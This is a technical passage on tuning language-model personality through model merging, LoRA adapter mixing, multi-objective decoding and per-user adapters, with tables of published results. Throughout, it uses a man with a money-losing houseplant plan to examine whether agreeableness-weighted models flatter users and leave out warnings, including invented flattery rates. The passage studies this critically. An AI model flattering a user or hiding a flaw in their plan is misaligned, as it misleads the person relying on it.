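The first reward, R₁, is highest at θ = 0 and the second, R₂, at θ = 1, so the two specialised models have these values of θ. R₂ falls four times as steeply as R₁ on either side of its peak. Merging the models with coefficient λ on the second gives θ = λ, so the slider covers every value from 0 to 1.

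With equal objective weights, the weighted reward is −0.5θ² − 2(θ − 1)². Its slope, −θ − 4(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.8, so the best model has θ = 0.8. Merging the models with equal weights gives θ = 0.5. The best model scores −0.40 and the merged model scores −0.625, so a user who sets the slider to match their preferences gets a loss 56% larger than the best model's. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

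| Weight on R₂ | Best θ | θ when λ = μ | Best weighted reward | Weighted reward when λ = μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.19 | −0.26 |

Rame and colleagues derive the correction for rewards of this shape. The best coefficient on each model is proportional to μᵢηᵢ, where ηᵢ is the curvature of reward i around its peak. Here the products are 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 4, which gives the second model a share of 2/2.5 = 0.8.

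Suppose R₁ rewards agreeableness and R₂ rewards bluntness. A user who asks for equal amounts gets θ = 0.5, which the first row of the table shows is the best model for someone who puts 0.8 on agreeableness and only 0.2 on bluntness. Putting more weight on bluntness still makes the model blunter, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect the error. If the two curvatures were swapped, the model would be blunter than the user wanted. Which error would occur in a real assistant is an open question, because none of the merging experiments described here trains an agreeableness reward.

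In a model with one parameter, the developer could fix the slider by dividing R₂ by 4 before asking users for their weights, or by searching for λ on validation prompts. A real network has billions of parameters, and the ratio between the two curvatures may differ from parameter to parameter.

### When the best model lies off the path

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y. The rewards are

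r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialised models sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal weights, the two rewards are equally steep in x, so the best x is halfway between the models, at 2. The second reward is four times as steep in y, so the best y is 80% of the way towards the second model, at −0.6. Merging applies the same λ to every parameter, so x and y must move the same fraction of the way. A merged model with x at 2 therefore has y at 0, and no choice of λ gives the best point, (2, −0.6).

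The best model has a weighted reward of −2.60, compared with −3.50 for equal merging. The best point on the line between the two models is about (2.43, −0.43), with a reward of −2.86. Choosing λ carefully therefore recovers most, but not all, of the loss in this example.

Rame and colleagues bound this remaining loss for quadratic rewards to which each parameter contributes separately. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter, and suppose each specialised model beats the other by the same margin Δ on its own reward. For a user with equal weights, the loss is then at most Δ × [(M − 1)/(2(M + 1))]². That is about 3% of the margin when M is 2, 17% when M is 10, and never more than 25%. The bound assumes that the developer has found the best λ. Rame and colleagues also suggest giving each parameter its own coefficient based on its curvature, but estimating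 curvature for billions of parameters is hard.

Real networks are not quadratic, and Shi and colleagues prove with a counterexample that merging has further problems. In their example, a two-layer network chooses among three replies and initially gives them equal odds. Each of three rewards is 1 for its own reply and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the best model for reward i gives reply i a logit of 1 and the others 0. That logit of 1 is the product of a weight of 1 in the first layer and a weight of 1 in the second. Merging multiplies both weights by λᵢ, so the merged model gives reply i a logit of λᵢ².

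For a user with weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits equal to those weights, or to the weights plus some constant t, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the policy. To match it, a merged model would need coefficients of √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Since no square is negative, t can't be below 0, so the coefficients add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3), or about 1.39. Merging coefficients must add up to 1, so no merged model matches the best policy.

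The loss in this case is small. With λ equal to μ, the merged model gives the reply the user doesn't care about with probability 27% instead of 23%. Shi and colleagues' theorem shows that, under the usual KL penalty, merging isn't guaranteed to serve every user whose objective is a weighted sum of the rewards, but it doesn't show that the loss in a language model is large.

The counterexample also depends on the coefficients adding up to 1, which some merging methods don't require. *Task arithmetic* subtracts the starting model's parameters from each specialised model's, scales each difference and adds the results back. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) writes this as θ_new = θ_base + Σₖ λₖτₖ, where τₖ is the difference for model k. In Shi and colleagues' network, the starting parameters can all be 0, so coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 would reproduce the best policy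 exactly. The developer would still have to find those coefficients, which differ from the user's weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

### Training better ingredients

Xie and colleagues' fix, Bone Soup, is to train each model that goes into the merge on a mixture of rewards dominated by one, instead of on a single reward. With two objectives, the first "backbone" model might train on 60% r₁ and 40% r₂, and the second on the reverse. In the two-parameter example, these models have parameters (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their midpoint, (2, −0.58), has a weighted reward of −2.601, compared with the best possible −2.600.

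The user's weights μ no longer work as merging coefficients, because each backbone model is already trained on a mixture of rewards. Xie and colleagues put these mixtures in a matrix B, with one column per backbone model, and solve μ = Bλ for the merging coefficients, λ = B⁻¹μ. If two backbone models are trained on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures of r₁ and r₂, a user who wants 60% of r₁ and 40% of r₂ gets the first model unchanged, and a user with equal weights gets half of each.

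The same formula can work poorly for extreme preferences. For a user who wants only r₁, it gives coefficients of 3 and −2, which still add up to 1 but extrapolate well beyond the two models. In the two-parameter example, the merged model lands at about (1, 0.06), where r₁ is −0.87, while the best model for this user is at (1, 1) and scores 0. An ordinary rewarded soup has a specialist at exactly (1, 1). Raising the dominant share to 80% lessens the problem by changing the coefficients to 1.33 and −0.33.

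Shi and colleagues found that negative coefficients can make a merged model fail completely. When they merged two models with coefficients of 3 and −2, the merged model just repeated a single word. The models that Bone Soup merges resemble each other more than separately specialised models do, so the same coefficients move the parameters a shorter distance. Xie and colleagues report no such collapse with Bone Soup.

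In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues choose the dominant share from 60%, 70% and 80% after short trial runs. They use the more common convention for hypervolume, in which higher is better. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama 2, Bone Soup scored 1.24 and a rewarded soup 1.06. For helpfulness and humour, they scored 1.24 and 1.12. The gap was largest for Reddit summaries, where Bone Soup scored 1.12 and the rewarded soup 0.61. Rewards-in-Context scored 1.23 on that task but followed the weights less reliably.

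Bone Soup's advantage depended on its merging coefficients as well as its backbone models. In long question-answering, when Xie and colleagues merged the backbone models directly in the user's proportions, the result was worse than a rewarded soup for factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the other two pairs of objectives they tried. Some of the advantage may also come from pushing the merged model further from the starting model, by an amount tuned on validation data. Reward models and GPT-4, rather than human raters, did all the judging.

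Bone Soup also makes it harder to add an objective. A rewarded soup requires training only one more model, but every ingredient in Bone Soup trains on every reward, so adding agreeableness later would mean retraining them all. However, the agreeable model would train with some weight on helpfulness, which might make it flatter the man less often. With the invented scores and β at 0.1, a model trained on 60% agreeableness and 40% helpfulness would flatter him 65% of the time, compared with 98% for one trained only on agreeableness.

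### Combining answers instead of parameters

Shi and colleagues leave the specialised models alone and combine their predictions. At each step of a reply, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and their method, multi-objective decoding, picks the token with the highest product

π₁^μ₁ × π₂^μ₂ × … × πₙ^μₙ.

Multiplying the models follows from the formula for the best policy. Each ideal specialised model multiplies the starting probabilities by the exponential of its own reward divided by β. Raising that model's probabilities to the power μᵢ turns its reward rᵢ into μᵢrᵢ, and multiplying the models together adds the weighted rewards. For whole replies, the product is proportional to π*, the best policy for the weighted sum, and the objective weights need no correction for curvature. In practice, the method works token by token, so it only approximates this result, and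 it has to run every specialised model for every reply.

In one test, Shi and colleagues took three Llama 2 models, trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and either merged them or decoded from them together. The table gives the average reward-model scores for three of the weightings.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Weighted total |
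|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Merging | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Decoding | −0.19 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 1/3 each | Merging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1/3 each | Decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Merging | 1.34 | −0.55 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Decoding | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Decoding had the higher total at seven of the ten mixed weightings, and merging at the other three, including the two with the most weight on helpfulness. At all ten, the merged model was more helpful, less harmless and less humorous than the decoded one. Merging seems to have favoured helpfulness whatever weights the user chose, as the curvature example suggests it would. The comparison can't prove this, because decoding is also an approximation and may underweight helpfulness.

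The equal weighting also tests linear mode connectivity, Rame and colleagues' first hypothesis. Choosing one of the three specialised models at random would give average scores of 0.32 for helpfulness, 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.60 for humour. The merged model scores higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness and humour, so the hypothesis fails here. The merged model's weighted total of 0.39 is also slightly below the 0.41 average for a random choice, although a difference that small could be noise.

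In another experiment, which replaced the KL penalty with a less common one, Shi and colleagues merged three models trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The merged model averaged 51.7 across five qualities, lower than any of the three original models, which averaged between 54.4 and 56.9.

### Good averages and broken passages

Open-source developers mostly merge models for a different purpose, to combine skills such as coding and mathematics, and they have several methods besides plain averaging. TIES-Merging builds on task arithmetic and resolves conflicts where two models have changed a parameter in opposite directions. DARE drops many of the changes as redundant before merging, and developers often combine it with TIES. *Language Models are Super Mario*, the 2023 paper that introduced DARE, reported that merged models often beat the models they came from and that DARE produced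 larger gains in decoder models, the type behind chat assistants, than in encoder models.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested four families of language model and found that task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged. With at least four, it reliably beat the best of the models being merged in three of the families. TIES performed about as well as the starting model. However, these tests measured accuracy on standard tasks, which doesn't establish whether a merged model writes well.

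Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, studied merging as a way to match diverse human preferences. They tested task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES on sixteen models ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tried both interpolation, which stays between the models, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. Merging could cause the text to degenerate in places even when overall performance seemed to improve. The range of model sizes suggests that the problem isn't limited to small models.

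A possible reason is that a decoder model generates text from left to right, so each token depends on the ones before it. *DARTS* (2026) reports that merging shifts a decoder model's internal representations by different amounts at different positions in the text. A shift that does little harm on average could do a lot of harm at a particular position, although this link to Qing and colleagues' finding is a guess.

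An overall score is also a poor way to find such faults. In a reply to the man with the houseplant boxes, the damaged passage might be a compliment about his choice of ferns or the sentence about losing £3 a box. A reward model that scores the reply as a whole may give both cases nearly the same score.

The same weakness affects a safeguard that Rame and colleagues propose. They worry that personalised models could reinforce people's biases, and suggest that specialised models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set bounds on what users can choose. For agreeableness, this would mean checking the most agreeable model before users can merge it with others. But a merged model can have faults that the models it was made from lack, and a continuous slider offers far more merged models than a developer could inspect. The developer would at least have to test merged models at many settings,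 including some well away from the ends of the slider.

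## Combining adapters for each user at inference

A server that merges whole models has to recompute billions of parameters whenever a user changes the objective weights. LoRA avoids this by training only a few small matrices, called an adapter, which the server can switch on, switch off or reweight without changing the rest of the model. Adapters are also small enough for each user to have one, so an adapter can represent an objective that many users share, such as bluntness, or one person's habits and tastes.

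### What an adapter adds to a model

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes a list of 4,096 numbers and returns another list of the same length. It has 16,777,216 parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W frozen and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts it:

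W + BA.

The adapter's rank, r, sets how thin A and B are. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many as W. A condenses the input to 16 numbers, and B turns them into 4,096 adjustments to the output. The product BA is as large as W, but its adjustments depend on the input only through those 16 numbers.

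Hu and colleagues guessed that this would be enough because the changes that fine-tuning makes have a simple structure. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a rank of up to 12,288, they found that adapters of rank one or two could suffice. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model's behaviour. (LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, which the formulas below treat as part of B.)

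In "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models", GPT-3 takes up 350 GB and an adapter for it takes up 35 MB. Storing 100 adapted versions therefore requires about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

A developer can add BA into W before the model runs, which makes replies no slower, and can later subtract it and add a different adapter. This works well when everyone wants the same adapter. But servers usually process several users' requests together, and Hu and colleagues note that this becomes difficult when each request needs a different adapter folded into W. The alternative is to keep the adapters separate. With one adapter for agreeableness and one for bluntness, the output for an input x is

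Wx + λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x.

Moving the slider changes only λ₁ and λ₂. All users' requests pass through the same small matrices, and the server scales the results by each user's coefficients. At rank 16, the two adapters add about 1.6% to the multiplications for this matrix, although these small extra steps can still slow a reply.

Adding adapters this way is exact for one matrix, but the whole network is still non-linear. The earlier problems with merging therefore remain, including that linear mode connectivity can fail and that the best merging coefficients can differ from the objective weights.

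### Why averaging A and B separately goes wrong

A developer can combine two adapters into one by averaging their products, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, or by averaging the two Bs, averaging the two As and multiplying the results. The two methods give different models.

Suppose a network has two input signals, one for "the man has expressed a hope" and one for "his plan contains an error", and two adapters of rank 1. The agreeable adapter responds to the hope with encouragement, and the blunt adapter responds to the error with correction. Averaging the adapters' matrix products keeps both responses at half strength, so the error in his plan, a £3 loss on each houseplant box, still leads only to correction.

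Averaging the matrices separately gives an A that reads both signals at half strength and a B that writes both responses at half strength. The £3 loss now produces a quarter-strength correction and an equally strong encouragement. Neither adapter ever responded to an error with encouragement. (Signals in a real network don't come with such tidy labels.)

In general, averaging separately gives

(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂) = λ₁²B₁A₁ + λ₂²B₂A₂ + λ₁λ₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

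The last part contains the *cross terms*, which pair one adapter's B with the other's A. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, the first adapter keeps 4% of its strength and the second 64%, while each cross term has a coefficient of 0.16. Weighting the As and Bs by the square roots of the coefficients would restore the adapters to 20% and 80%, but raise the coefficient of each cross term to 0.4.

The result can also depend on details that have no effect on either adapter alone. As with the query and key matrices, flipping the signs of both A and B leaves their product unchanged. But if a developer averages A and B separately across an adapter and its flipped copy, both averages are zero, whereas averaging the products would leave the adapter unchanged. If both adapters have the same A, the two methods give the same result.

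Most research on the cross terms has been in federated learning, where devices or institutions train on their own data and send a server only their adapters. *PreLort* (2026) derives the same mismatch for any number of participants. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they do not correspond to any participant's own adaptation, and says they make separate averaging fragile when participants' data differ.

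Common software nevertheless offers separate averaging. AdapterHub's guide *Merging Adapters* describes it as the default in an open-source adapter library. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes a "linear" option that also combines the As and Bs separately, and works only when the adapters have equal rank. PEFT, the name of Hugging Face's library, stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

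The same library can combine adapters exactly by concatenating their matrices. It stacks the A matrices vertically and places the B matrices side by side, with the coefficients multiplied in, so that the product of the two combined matrices is the weighted sum of the original products. Hugging Face recommends trying this method first. However, the ranks add, so two adapters of rank 16 become one of rank 32, and combining many adapters can use up the available memory.

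Developers can shrink the result with singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of a lower rank. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) did this after averaging adapters and retained 94.6% of the singular-value energy, a measure of the update's overall size. Those adapters were all trained on chest X-rays, so they probably had more in common than adapters for opposed preferences would.

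It is less clear how much the cross terms matter in practice. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined adapters for different skills on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Its version of concatenation beat existing merging methods by an average of 43% on mathematical word problems that called for code. That method also learned separate coefficients for each layer from a small sample of data, which may account for some of the gain. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found improvements from merging image-model adapters under both exact and separate averaging. Cross terms therefore don't always ruin a merge, but a developer who offers a slider between bluntness and agreeableness has little reason to accept them when the exact sum is easy to compute.

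### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, were among the first to use merging to give individual users the manner they asked for. They defined six preferences as three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Easy for an elementary school pupil | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with full background |
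| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

A simulated user picked one side of each pair, which gives eight combinations. The choice between friendly and unfriendly is close to the control that this report's example user might want, although neither side's description mentions agreement or disagreement.

The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For 10,000 prompts, the larger Tulu-30B generated pairs of responses under a stated preference, and GPT-4, in place of human annotators, chose the response that fitted the preference better. The researchers also included neutral and negative responses, so that the reward model learned to rank good fits above neutral responses and neutral responses above bad fits. They then used PPO and LoRA adapters to train a separate policy for each preference, and merged the three policies that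 matched a user's choices.

The formula in the paper allows any merging coefficients that sum to 1, but the experiments treated preferences as on or off. They therefore tested whether merging can combine three choices, not whether intermediate coefficients produce a smooth range from friendly to unfriendly. The formula also adds up whole policies, so it doesn't specify whether the researchers averaged the products BA or averaged the matrices A and B separately.

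Jang and colleagues mainly compared their method with Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains one policy on all eight combinations of preferences. The developer adds the user's three preferences to the prompt, the policy writes a response, and a single reward model scores the response once for each preference. Training uses the average of the three scores. A single reward model worked better than separate ones, which they attribute to the difficulty of putting different models' scores on a common scale.

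The evaluation compared six methods on 50 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 judged one set of comparisons and 24 crowdworkers judged another. For each pair of replies, a judge decided which one better fitted each of the three preferences. A reply won the comparison if it won on more preferences than it lost. It could therefore win by being friendlier and shorter even if it was too difficult for the user to understand.

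The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, leaving out ties.

| Method | How it uses preferences | GPT-4 judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu-7B | Ignores them | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | Ignores them and trains on general quality | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Prompting | States them in the prompt, with no extra training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Multitask training | Imitates responses that GPT-4 preferred | 52.99% | 52.20% |
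| Prompted-MORL | Trains one policy on every combination | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Personalized Soups | Merges separately trained policies | 55.23% | 55.29% |

Personalized Soups ranked first in GPT-4's evaluations, but Prompted-MORL ranked first in the crowdworkers'. When the two were compared directly, Personalized Soups won 174 to 154 with GPT-4 as the judge, and Prompted-MORL won 86 to 67 with crowdworkers as the judges. Either margin could easily be due to chance.

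The human averages are also less certain than they appear in the table. The detailed counts in the appendix add up to 30 prompts per combination instead of 50, and they don't match the published averages. Recalculating from those counts gives about 57.5% for multitask training, 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for Personalized Soups. The researchers also used the 50 evaluation prompts to choose which saved version of each policy to keep, so the results may overstate how well the trained methods would do on new prompts.

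Merging still did reasonably well, given that none of its policies had trained on a combination of preferences. It also needed less training to add new preferences. When Jang and colleagues introduced sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose from 8 to 16. They retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 but trained only two new policies for Personalized Soups. Personalized Soups then won 59.06% of its decided comparisons with Prompted-MORL. Only GPT-4 judged this extension, and GPT-4 had already favoured merging more than people did.

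They argue that merging scales better because the number of policies grows linearly with the number of preference pairs, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. However, MAESTRO later showed that a model that reads preferences from its prompt doesn't need to train on every combination.

The personalised methods were also less helpful in general than ordinary RLHF, which ranked first when GPT-4 chose the more helpful reply without considering users' preferences. Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL and multitask training were about as helpful as the original Tulu-7B, and prompting alone was clearly less helpful. A user who chose a concise, unfriendly assistant might accept this loss, since general helpfulness partly measures what other people like.

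The paper and its appendices report no test of truthfulness or sycophancy. Most of the prompts ask for information or a piece of writing, such as an explanation of a lung disease or an itinerary for Switzerland. A few contain a dubious idea, such as whether a crane could lift Mount Everest, but hardly any express a personal hope that a model could flatter. The results therefore can't show whether the friendly policy would tell the man with the houseplants about his £3 loss.

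An example in the appendix suggests that a model's style can affect its factual answers. The merged models were asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The expert, informative and friendly model replied that it can count as both. With the same settings but an unfriendly style, the model called it a herbaceous perennial and not a fruit. The sassy, informative model for schoolchildren added a story about ancient Greeks and Romans hiding love letters in bananas. The friendly expert was closest, since a banana is a fruit that grows on a giant herb. This isn't sycophancy, because the user expressed no view, and a small model might give different answers to the same question anyway. But if a style setting can change a factual answer, it could also change the model's assessment of a user's business plan.

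### An adapter trained on one person's data

Personalized Soups needs an adapter for every preference users can choose. The other approach trains an adapter for each user on their past behaviour, without asking them to name any preferences.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced their version, One PEFT Per User, in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on other people's data so that it could do the task, then froze it and trained a LoRA adapter on one user's history. The adapter learns to predict the user's ratings if the history contains products and ratings, or the next token if it contains only text, such as old tweets.

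The tests covered 100 of the most active users and seven tasks, including tagging films, rating products and writing headlines. Users' histories averaged about 56 to 960 items, depending on the task. A personal adapter raised accuracy at film tagging from 47.8% to 60.0% and reduced the average error in product rating from 0.223 to 0.179.

Adapters also worked better than retrieval when a user's history was unlike the current question. Retrieval searches that history for relevant items and adds them to the prompt. With the history restricted to the items least similar to the question, retrieval's accuracy at predicting which paper a researcher had cited fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the personal adapter's stayed at 68.3%. On titles for scholarly papers, both methods did worse with the restricted history, but the adapter still outperformed retrieval.

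This method learns only from the user's record. Unlike a soup of trained objectives, it has no reward for helpfulness or agreeableness. That is reasonable for film tags, where the user's own choice is by definition the right answer. If the man's record consisted of replies he had liked, most of them flattering, the same training would teach the model to flatter him. This is an inference, since none of the seven tasks involves assessing a claim or a plan.

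Training an adapter for every user also takes a lot of compute and storage. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024), in *Personalized Pieces*, put the requirements for product ratings at about 20 minutes on a graphics card and 17 MB per user. Their method builds a new user's adapter from parts of other people's. They group users by their histories, choose the most active person in each of 50 groups, and train an adapter for each of these "sharers". They then divide each adapter into pieces, each consisting of the matrices B and A at one layer.

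Each piece has a gate, a list of numbers trained to match the inputs for which the piece is useful. To build an adapter for a new user, the system runs the user's history through the model, scores the pieces at each layer by how well their gates match that history, and adds up the products BA of the best-scoring pieces, giving better matches more weight. The new adapter needs no training, and the system only has to record which pieces it used and in what proportions.

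This method reached 99.28% of One PEFT Per User's performance on the classification tasks, with about a seventh of the computation and a thirty-eighth of the storage. Compared with the other methods, it did especially well for users with fewer than 20 items of history. Because it adds products, it creates no cross terms within a layer. It can still combine one person's piece at one layer with another person's at the next, although the two were never trained together. The results suggest this caused little trouble on these tasks.

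Tan, Liu and Jiang warn that borrowing pieces of other users' adapters could spread biases from one person's data to others. A tendency to flatter might also spread this way to users who never asked for it.

### Adapters generated from a profile

More recent work avoids training for each user by training a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called Profile-to-PEFT. A language model first summarises the user's history, and a search adds a few past items relevant to the current question. If the user already has a written profile, the system uses that instead. A second model converts the text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes this list, along with labels for the layer and type of matrix, and produces an A and a B for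 each matrix that needs an adapter.

The developer trains the hypernetwork on many users so that the adapters it produces help the model predict what those users did next. The hypernetwork can then produce a new user's adapter in one pass, which makes deployment 33 times faster than training an adapter for each user. Training on more varied users improved the results, but just adding more users made little difference.

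Using Qwen2.5-7B, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% accuracy on classification, against 56.8% for One PEFT Per User, which trains an adapter on each user's own data. Profile-to-PEFT's text also matched users' real text more closely, with an average overlap score of 0.244 against 0.221. But One PEFT Per User was more accurate on news categories, at 78.1% against 71.6%, and predicted product ratings with less error.

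For open-ended replies, Tan, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply suited the user's profile, and their method scored highest. A flattering reply could score well on this scale. If the profile described someone who values encouragement, a judge asked only about fit would have no clear reason to mark down a reply that left out the £3.

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) moves the whole process to the user's device. The device generates the adapter once, or only occasionally, and stores it. It can then delete the hypernetwork's extra parameters. The hypernetwork makes the adapter by choosing coefficients for a set of shared "principal" matrices. This is close to mixing shared adapters by a user's weights, except that the matrices are learned in training and have no names. A user could turn down an adapter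 called "agreeableness", but would not know how to adjust the coefficient of an unnamed matrix.

### Storage, privacy and inspection

The designs differ in what they keep about a user and what that user can check.

| Design | Stored for each user | Needed from the user | Most readable record of the user's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapters, one per objective | A few coefficients | Chosen weights | Named objectives and their weights |
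| One PEFT Per User | About 17 MB | A history, averaging 56 to 960 items in the tests | The history used for training |
| Personalized Pieces | About 0.45 MB | A history, which can be short | List of sharers whose pieces it used, with weights |
| Profile-to-PEFT | A profile or a generated adapter | A profile or a history | The profile text |

The figure for Personalized Pieces is 17 MB divided by 38, and excludes the pool of pieces that all users share. One PEFT Per User would need about 17 TB for a million users. A large company can afford that much storage, so the 20 minutes of training per user are probably the greater obstacle. Shared objective adapters need neither that much storage nor training for each user, but someone must first collect comparisons for each objective and train the adapters.

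Shared adapters also reveal the least about a person, because the provider needs to know only the weights. With One PEFT Per User, people can keep their history from the provider by training the adapter themselves, but *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they may not have the hardware. A personal adapter alone is the most private version, but it scored 68.3% at identifying citations, compared with 79.7% for one combined with retrieval and a written profile. Tan, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that those additions expose the user's data to whoever runs the central model.

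Personalized Pieces asks sharers to release part of their adapters to other people. Its performance held up when they released only 20% of their pieces, and Tan, Liu and Jiang argue that this protects privacy. But their main experiments measure how well the assembled adapters work, not whether an attacker could recover a sharer's data from the pieces. Profile-to-PEFT protects privacy only when the hypernetwork runs locally, because on a company's server it would still need the person's profile.

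In all of these designs, users cannot tell what an adapter does by reading it. They cannot interpret the 131,072 numbers for a single matrix, and Personalized Pieces' list of sharers shows where the pieces came from but not what they do. The profile text in Profile-to-PEFT is much easier to read, but the hypernetwork may infer things from it that the user would not expect. Putting the profile directly into the prompt removes one hidden step between the profile and the model's behavior, and its classification accuracy was only slightly lower, at 56.5% compared with 58.0% for the generated adapters.

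Named objectives are easier to understand, but the weight on an "agreeable" adapter doesn't reveal whether it softens criticism or drops it.

Comparing replies with the adapter on and off is an easier way to test it. Hugging Face's guide does this with one adapter for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and another for mental health advice. Asked in Hinglish how to get rid of sad feelings, the model with the first adapter gave a short Hinglish reply with little concrete advice. With the second, it gave useful suggestions in the wrong language, and with the two merged, it gave useful suggestions in Hinglish. The man with the houseplants could ask about his plan with his adapter on and then off, and check both replies for the £3. But he would have to suspect a problem before he thought of doing this, and the developer can't do it for him if the adapter exists only on his phone.

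## How a user's weights are set

The man with the houseplant boxes needs weights on helpfulness and agreeableness before any of these methods can work for him. He could state the numbers himself or pick a named style with preset weights. He could compare sample answers and let a system work out the weights from his choices, or the system could infer them from his ratings and behaviour without asking him.

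| Route | What the system records | What the user can see | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating weights | The numbers | The numbers and their labels | Move the slider back |
| Picking a named style | The name of the style | The name and a short description | Pick another style |
| Comparing sample answers | The answers shown, the choices made and the fitted weights | The choices, and the weights if the provider shows them | Repeat the comparisons |
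| Ratings and behaviour | A log of use and the weights fitted to it | Often only the replies | Delete the log and have the provider refit the weights |

The later routes ask less of the user, but they also make it harder to find out why the assistant behaves as it does.

### Stating the weights

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people set a chatbot's personality on eight sliders with five points each. The system inserted the slider values into the prompt with every message, so it neither mixed rewards nor merged parameters. The researchers wrote a description of the behaviour they wanted at each of the 40 slider points. Each setting therefore had a defined meaning, whereas the effect of an objective weight such as 0.4 depends on the other weights, the scale of the rewards and the starting model.

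*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find their preferences hard to put into words, and so struggle to say exactly what weights they want. In the earlier example, the softened reply was the best one only for agreeableness weights between 0.40 and 0.475. A man who wanted that reply could easily have rounded his weight up to 0.5 and been flattered, though he could at least see the 0.5 and change it.

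### Named styles and ChatGPT's Characteristics

A user can choose a named style instead of setting numerical weights. As of September 2026, ChatGPT has a default style and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI recommends Candid for checking plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way" and says its replies point out risks and gaps. Friendly is warm and chatty, but its replies are also supposed to bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes. Going by these descriptions, either style should tell the man that he will lose £3 a box.

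OpenAI added finer controls in December 2025. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*, reported that users could set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji use, and headers and lists to "More", "Less" or "Default". By June 2026, these four controls were called Characteristics. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, they change the style of replies but not the model's capabilities. More warmth should make ChatGPT sound kinder and more sincere, while less warmth should give an equally long and complete answer in a neutral tone.

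These settings resemble objective weights only in their interface. OpenAI describes them as changes of style and does not say that it merges parameters or mixes rewards. In January 2026, OpenAI titled a change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that written instructions at least partly shape the model's personality.

OpenAI illustrates the warmth control with a request for tips on a job interview. Both sample answers recommend practising and preparing a few examples or stories. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" but leaves out the more neutral one's advice to research the company. The request contains no mistaken belief or bad plan, so the example can't show whether extra warmth would soften a warning or remove it.

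Some of the examples for the named styles are more revealing. One user has waited an hour for a reply to a message and asks whether they are overthinking it. Friendly and Candid both start with "Probably", while Default starts by reassuring the user that such worry is normal. Another user asks about teaching a raccoon to use a tennis racket. Default answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really", although both go on to say that raccoons are dexterous. These two answers give nearly the same facts but might lead the user to different plans.

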